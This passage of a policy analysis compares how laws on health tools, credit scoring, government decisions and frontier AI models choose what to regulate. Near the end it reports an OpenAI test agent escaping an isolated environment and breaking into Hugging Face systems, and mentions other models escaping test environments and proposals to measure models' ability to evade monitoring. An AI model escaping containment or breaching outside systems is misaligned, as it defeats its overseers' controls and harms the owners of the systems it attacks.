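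The rule's wording is broader than that example suggests. The cost score's inputs included age and sex, so the rule would have required a hospital to identify it. Once a tool is identified, the duty to reduce discrimination covers its use as a whole, not only the characteristic that prompted the review. But a hospital that identified the score because of age might never have compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. The criticism applies more directly to chest X-ray models. La Cava and colleagues say these have performed worse for underserved patients without using any protected characteristic.

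The rule does not cover a tool that works poorly for everyone. Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases at Michigan Medicine, but a hospital using it would be discriminating only if its errors unfairly affected a protected group.

### The cost of covering every tool

Age is an input to many clinical scores, including the kidney equations and the CHADS₂ stroke score, so the duty to identify tools covers much of everyday medicine. HHS's civil rights office estimated that an organization could review all its tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava and colleagues think this estimate is orders of magnitude too low, since reviewing the kidney formula alone took ten months.

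If a hospital uses 400 tools and a basic check of each takes 20 hours, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for four people. A large health system could afford that, but a small rural hospital probably could not.

Some checks are impossible, however many staff a hospital has, because it has too few patients. The rule also covers discrimination based on combinations of characteristics, such as being an older Black woman. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital by race, sex, age and preferred language. About 65% of the smallest groups had enough patients to reveal a large difference in how often an outcome occurred, such as 20% against 50%, but only 20% had enough to reveal a difference of 40% against 50%. Those records covered more than eight years at a large urban hospital, and most hospitals have fewer.

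Hospitals also don't know which differences count as discrimination. If an outcome is more common in one group, a score generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values across groups, as the COMPAS dispute showed. La Cava and colleagues object that the rule seems to demand a design that often does not exist. They also warn that hospitals may avoid the extra work by buying tools that don't use protected characteristics, even when those tools perform worse or are less fair.

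They would instead start with tools that affect outcomes with well-documented disparities, such as waiting times in emergency departments. This would shorten the list and would have put the cost score near the top, because racial differences in access to care were well known. They also want the government to publish a standard guide, with expectations scaled to what each hospital can afford.

### Enforcement after 2025

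The rule is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in effect.

Enforcement is less secure. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination in European law. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over decision tools to allege disparate impact. But in 2026 HHS issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact to find discrimination under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

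Section 1557 relies on older civil rights laws, including Title VI, for enforcement. It is uncertain how far the change weakens the rule on decision tools, but the change matters most for tools like the cost score. That score never used race, so a complaint about it would have to rest on its effects. A patient could still challenge the kidney equations as disparate treatment because they used race explicitly.

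Patients can also sue under Section 1557 without waiting for the government, but they first have to learn that a score affected their care. The rule does not require anyone to tell them, though HHS described doing so as a best practice.

### The dispute over clinical risk scores

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues welcomed the 2024 rule and called for more oversight in a commentary in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don’t forget about the algorithms*, they point out that no regulatory body oversees clinical risk scores, although 65% of American physicians use decision-support tools every month. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices by late 2024. Isaac Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, grants that a score with a handful of variables is less opaque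 than AI, but says it is still only as good as its data and the variables experts chose, so it should meet the same standards if it affects care.

A viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* had argued the opposite about the draft rule. According to HealthITAnalytics' *More Legal Clarification Needed For Clinical Algorithm Development, Use*, the viewpoint distinguishes differential care from discriminatory care. Good medicine depends on treating patients differently by age or sex, because diseases take different courses in different people. HHS gave examples of possible discrimination but did not define it. The viewpoint predicted that the most cautious hospitals would drop any tool that used a protected characteristic. Most others would just add a disclaimer that the tool does not replace clinical judgment, which would do little to reduce disparities. The American Hospital Association had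 a similar worry and urged HHS not to let beneficial algorithms be "over-deterred".

The race multiplier in the kidney equations was defensible as differential care in diagnosis but hard to defend at the transplant cutoff. A rule based on use can distinguish between these two uses. A hospital can apply such a rule only if somebody explains which differences in care are acceptable. La Cava and colleagues, who support the rule, also ask for that guidance.

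The two sides differ more on what to do until the guidance exists. The *JAMA* viewpoint recommended that HHS hold off, and that the FDA regulate interpretable algorithms lightly when they are used for conditions that are neither life-threatening nor time-critical. Considering the stakes is sensible, but leniency toward interpretable algorithms assumes that doctors will notice when a readable formula is wrong, and they used the race multiplier for two decades. The forecast that hospitals would abandon useful tools is plausible, but it was about a draft, and HHS later added the "reasonable efforts" wording to clarify what hospitals must do.

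### Labels for predictive software

Hospitals can't review a commercial tool without information from its developer. A second American rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), was meant to give them that information. ONC, part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), ONC's rule applies to developers, while the Section 1557 rule applies to the hospitals and other organizations that use the tools.

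ONC's rule applies to "predictive decision support interventions". ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines these as technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training data" and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. The definition covers both a logistic regression fitted to past cases and a neural network. It excludes a warning that goes off at a temperature chosen by a committee, because that threshold was not derived from training data. The rule is therefore narrower than Section 1557's.

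Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each such tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among these facts who built and paid for the tool, who it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

Such a label could have shown hospitals how Epic defined sepsis in its first sepsis model, and they might then have asked whether the model could warn anyone early. The labeling duty came late for that model, but many organizations were still using it in 2025.

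The rule had two large gaps. ONC (2024) narrowed the final version to tools that developers supply as part of their certified software. If a hospital connects another company's sepsis model to its records, the record developer does not have to label it, even when the alerts appear on the same screen. Developers also decide whether a tool meets the definition, and ONC does not check specific tools. A company that called its model a set of clinical rules could leave off the label, and a hospital would have trouble proving this wrong.

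The government is now withdrawing the labels. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI in its proposal. The final rule came out in October 2026. It cuts 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the labels among the requirements the rule eliminates. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it is weak evidence of what the labels cost.

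Most of the changes in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) take effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on January 1, 2027. Hospitals will keep their duties under Section 1557 but lose a main source of the information they need to carry them out. They can still demand that information in their contracts, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic.

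### Software that a clinician can check

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

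The last condition tests opacity more than complexity. A complex model could pass if the developer explained its recommendations well enough, and a three-input formula would fail if the vendor kept it secret. In practice, the condition favors simple models. A calculator that applied the old kidney equation, including its race multiplier, would probably have qualified for the exemption, because any doctor could look up the formula and the studies behind it.

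The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software used for urgent decisions from the exemption. A doctor facing an emergency has no time to examine a model's reasoning, so the agency treated an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. Under that reasoning, Epic's first model, which was already in wide use by 2022, needed oversight because of its purpose, even though it was a regression.

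In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance. Among other changes, it no longer plans to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The statute still requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. But nobody has to show that clinicians do this, or that they catch mistakes when they try, and experiments with readable models give little reason to assume that they do.

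### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is triggered by a decision's effect on a person. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

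The obvious way around Article 22 is to divide the work between two companies. One calculates a score and says it decided nothing. The other has an employee refuse the loan and says the decision wasn't automated. This is roughly what happened in a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the weights secret.

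The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to or refusing a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that the customer would have no protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

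SCHUFA has publicly described its scores as logistic regressions. This did not affect the ruling, but under the AI Act's guidelines a company could argue that such a score is not AI.

A second judgment, in February 2025, addressed what companies must tell people about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that telling people how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can work this out for any model by changing one input at a time, but if there are hundreds of inputs, it has to choose which changes to report.

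If Robodebt had run in Europe, Article 22 would have covered everyone who did not reply to the letters, because the software averaged their income and raised the debt automatically. A government could still have authorized the process by law, but only with suitable safeguards.

The rule would probably not have covered the Dutch student-grant profile. DUO's staff selected only a small share of the high-risk students for checks, so it is hard to argue that they drew strongly on the score alone. A visit to check on a student is also only a step toward a decision.

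The court set no threshold for "draws strongly". If 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 980 of them, it clearly relies on the score. If it refuses 600 and can explain accepting the other 400 by their income or savings, it probably doesn't. The bank holds the figures needed to settle the question, so an applicant may not be able to prove that Article 22 applies. Article 22 has applied since 2018, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to state more plainly when companies may automate decisions.

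### Canada's questionnaire

The GDPR's test either covers a system or does not, while Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making imposes more duties as the stakes rise. The directive has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of people who make administrative decisions. Its definition names rules-based systems and regression as well as neural networks, so it clearly includes simple models. Australia's proposed framework for automated decisions would be similarly broad.

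Before using a system, a department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions are about risk, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether it affects people's health or finances. Others are about what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts or testing the data. The total score places the system in one of four levels.

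| Level | Likely effects of the decisions | Share of the maximum score | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | 76–100% | A person |

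A department deducts 15% from its risk score if its answers on reducing risk earn at least 80% of the possible points.

Suppose a Canadian department wants to calculate benefit debts by averaging income, as Robodebt did. The rule replaces staff, affects people with little money and can leave them in debt for years, so it scores high on questions about these effects, but it scores low on whether the method is hard to explain. If its total score is 56% of the maximum, it is Level III, and a person has to make each final decision.

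The department then promises to test its data, consult outside experts and set up an appeals process, which brings it to the 80% mark. The system's score falls to 0.85 × 56%, or 47.6%. That puts it at Level II, where the software can issue debts without anyone reviewing them. Any system that starts between 51% and about 58% can drop to Level II in the same way.

The discount is reasonable if the safeguards work. Testing the averages against real payslips would have helped Robodebt's victims more than having an official approve each debt without investigating it. The weakness is that the department assesses itself. Officials who left averaging out of a proposal to Cabinet could also have answered a questionnaire too favourably.

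Departments must publish their assessments, which makes that harder. Even at Level II, they must get an outside review and publish a summary of it. They must also test the system for bias before launch, consult their lawyers, explain refusals and tell people how to appeal. A welfare lawyer who read that a department planned to average income could have objected before the first letter went out.

The questionnaire also adds points if an algorithm is a trade secret or hard to interpret, so a neural network gets somewhat more scrutiny than a formula with the same use. A formula can still reach a high level without those points.

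The directive has limited force because it is an internal government policy. The Treasury Board, which issued it, can discipline departments, but the directive does not give a person harmed by a system a separate right to compensation. It does not cover provinces, most hospitals or private companies. The Treasury Board last revised it in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make existing systems meet the new requirements.

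### California's treatment of spreadsheets

California's privacy agency regulates companies' automated decision-making, and its rules cover even a spreadsheet if it replaces human decisions. The rules took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to meet the main duties.

A 2024 draft classified the same spreadsheet software differently depending on how it was used. If a company runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find which characteristics its best managers share, then promotes junior staff who have them, the draft treated this as automated decision-making. It did not apply that label when a manager uses the spreadsheet to add up colleagues' ratings before choosing whom to promote.

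The duties apply to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. A company must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain a decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a company need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision.

California's rules would have applied to few of the best-known cases of harm from simple models. They do not bind government agencies, so a system like MiDAS or Robodebt would be exempt if a California agency ran it. The underlying privacy law also excludes nonprofits and much medical and financial data. The rules are mainly useful against private employers, landlords and schools.

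The agency also narrowed the trigger before it finished the rules. The 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces the human. It does not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the European court extended the law to scores that people rely on heavily.

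### Telling real review from nominal review

Any rule triggered by how autonomously a system operates gives institutions a reason to add a human reviewer at the end of the process. Suppose a landlord's software rejects 1,000 applicants, and an employee spends two minutes on each file and reverses five of the rejections. On paper, the employee has the training, information and authority that California requires. A regulator would have to show that the review was not genuine, but two minutes might be enough for an easy file.

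Courts can sometimes tell when human review of an automated decision is only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated. The drivers had the support of a union and lawyers, which most people who lose a flat or a loan do not have.

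To judge the reviewer by the number of reversals, a regulator needs to know how often the software is wrong. If the landlord's software is wrong about five applicants in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would reverse five decisions. If it is wrong about 200, a review that reverses only five is almost worthless.

An office can test whether a reviewer catches errors by adding files with known errors to the reviewer's pile and counting how many are caught. If 45 out of 50 such files passed through, the office would know that its safeguard did not work. None of these rules requires this test, although it costs little and works as well for a three-factor score as for a neural network.

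## Training-compute thresholds for general-purpose models

Rules triggered by use are hard to apply to general-purpose models because developers can't list every use in advance. Some dangers also appear during testing, before a model has any customers. For general-purpose models, the European Union, California and New York use a trigger based on size, measured by training compute, the number of operations used to fit the model.

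### Counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip designed for training AI models, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

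California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations of training compute. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices.

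Training a logistic regression takes far less compute than these thresholds. Suppose a lender fits one to 400,000 past loans with 80 inputs each, and the software goes through the data 100 times. On each pass, it performs about four operations per input per loan: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and another multiplication and addition to correct the coefficient.

400,000 × 80 × 100 × 4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^10

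This is about fifteen orders of magnitude below the EU's threshold. An A100 at full speed could do the computation in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If the lender switched to boosted trees that needed a million times as much computation, the total would still be about a billionth of the threshold.

Training-compute thresholds do not account for how many people a model affects. Robodebt's averaging rule used no training compute because it was not trained, but it produced debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

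### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Companies that rent out computing power can also confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model's design or data.

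A compute threshold also spares small developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and the chips for a run of 10^26 cost about $70 million. Few universities or startups could spend that much on one model.

Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict unseen text better, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objective. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it only to decide which developers have to report and test their models. The test results would determine which safeguards a model needs.

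A crude measure is acceptable for this purpose if the tests are not too burdensome, because a harmless model above the line only creates some extra work for its developer. A dangerous model below the line is a bigger problem, since the threshold triggers no review of it. Heim and Koessler answer that other rules should cover such models. They give bias in education, hiring and public services as examples of risks that depend on how people apply a model, and say that compute thresholds will usually make no sense there. Even the best-known defense of compute thresholds therefore does not support exempting a welfare score on the grounds that it is small.

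### Whether compute still tracks capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of these thresholds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of a threshold as a first filter. They accept that the relationship may weaken, but in 2024 they expected it to weaken gradually.

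One cause is better algorithms. Suppose reaching a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations, and researchers halve the requirement every year. After two years it takes 5 × 10^25, so a new model with the same ability falls below California's threshold. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, to get similar ability with much less compute.

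Another cause is the work developers do after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. They nevertheless recommended counting only pretraining, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total. The EU and California count the later stages too. Counting them now looks like the better choice, but it only partly solves the problem, because an operation used in later training may add far more ability than one used in pretraining.

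Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, though an older model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. If the threshold included computation at the time of use, it would depend on what each customer did with the model, and would lose its main advantage, that a regulator can apply it before release.

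Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 strengthen Hooker's case considerably. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most of the Claude models released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training, and many used considerably less. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. According to a reply to the post, Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more. Even so, a model can apparently be among the best in the world and stay below the threshold that California and New York chose.

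A lower threshold would cover more of these models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from April 2025, projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number grows faster each year, which could strain regulators, but it is far smaller than the number of risk scores in medicine alone. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could plausibly review 165 models.

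The right threshold may also depend on what a model is trained on. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on general models trained with more than 10^26 operations but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a model trained with much less compute could be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

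### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

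Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

loss = −(average of ln p)
perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If two developers use the same amount of training compute but one has a better algorithm, that developer's model has a lower perplexity.

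Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes him accepting that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

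The main one is that loss measures only pretraining. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their scores on a general measure of capability were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives another of Kaplan's comparisons:

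| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse by changing how they train a model, without making it weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one word in 100 contains a Z. If the model with a perplexity of 4 gave each of those words a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, but it could still write code or plan an attack as well as before. A standard test could exclude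 that trick, but developers would have a strong incentive to find others.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

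The two sides disagree less than Kaplan's job at a competitor of OpenAI suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues say that in his post he already named advances outside pretraining as a challenge. They also think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

The dispute is about which measure best tracks what a general-purpose model can do. None of these measures would help a regulator assess a risk score. A sepsis model does not predict text, so it has no perplexity in this sense, and it cannot evade monitoring, however many patients with sepsis it misses.

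### Risks that come from capability

Better predictions usually make a risk score less harmful if its target is sound, but a general-purpose model can become more dangerous as it improves. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. A model with access to tools can also take steps that nobody chose for it. Heim and Koessler note that more capable models may fail less often, but say there is not enough evidence to tell whether this outweighs the added danger.

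An incident in July 2026 shows how such a risk can arise before release. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an AI agent that ran on several of its models, and had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions for the test. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, describes how the agent escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has acknowledged a related problem in its own work, saying that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

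The agent's autonomy was part of the problem, because it acted without a person approving each step. But a sepsis regression with the same autonomy could not have broken into anything. Rules about credit, benefits or medical care would not have applied, because OpenAI was only running a test. This is the best argument for a trigger that takes effect before anyone has chosen a use, and compute is one of the few measures regulators can check that early.

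California is now considering rules aimed more directly at these dangers. After dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for independent testing during training and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A compute threshold could help officials decide where to look for recursive self-improvement, but could not show whether it was happening.

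### Switching to a simpler model

Any rule that applies only to complex models gives companies a reason to use simple ones. *Using classical statistics to avoid regulatory burden*, a consultant's blog post written soon after the 2023 executive order, recommends doing this. The consultant points out that a logistic regression needs far too few operations to come under the order, and says that one client got better results after replacing some complicated models with a regression. The consultant sells this service, and one client is weak evidence, but the story is believable because small regressions did about as well as anything else in the recidivism studies.

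Compute thresholds probably cause little switching from complex models to simpler ones. A lender's boosted trees and its logistic regression both take far fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so neither triggers the threshold's duties. If the lender uses a large language model to read applications, those duties fall mainly on the model's developer. The developer has a stronger reason than the lender to stay below the threshold, which it could do by training a slightly smaller general-purpose model or distilling a larger one.

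A legal definition of AI can give a lender a reason to switch to a method that falls outside it. Under the EU's AI Act, boosted trees used for credit scoring count as high-risk AI, while a points score that staff set by hand probably doesn't count as AI. Suppose the trees would wrongly refuse 300 of every 10,000 reliable applicants, and the hand-made score would wrongly refuse 400. A lender that switched to avoid the cost of compliance would wrongly refuse 100 more of every 10,000 reliable applicants, and would no longer have to test its system under the Act.

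Switching can also be good for applicants. If the simpler model is a published regression that also makes only 300 mistakes, outsiders can check it more easily with no loss of accuracy. The rule treats these two lenders the same because it is based on the type of model, not the number of mistakes. If the lender had the same duty to test either model for errors, it would still have a reason to choose the simpler one when it was accurate enough, because that model would be cheaper to test and explain.
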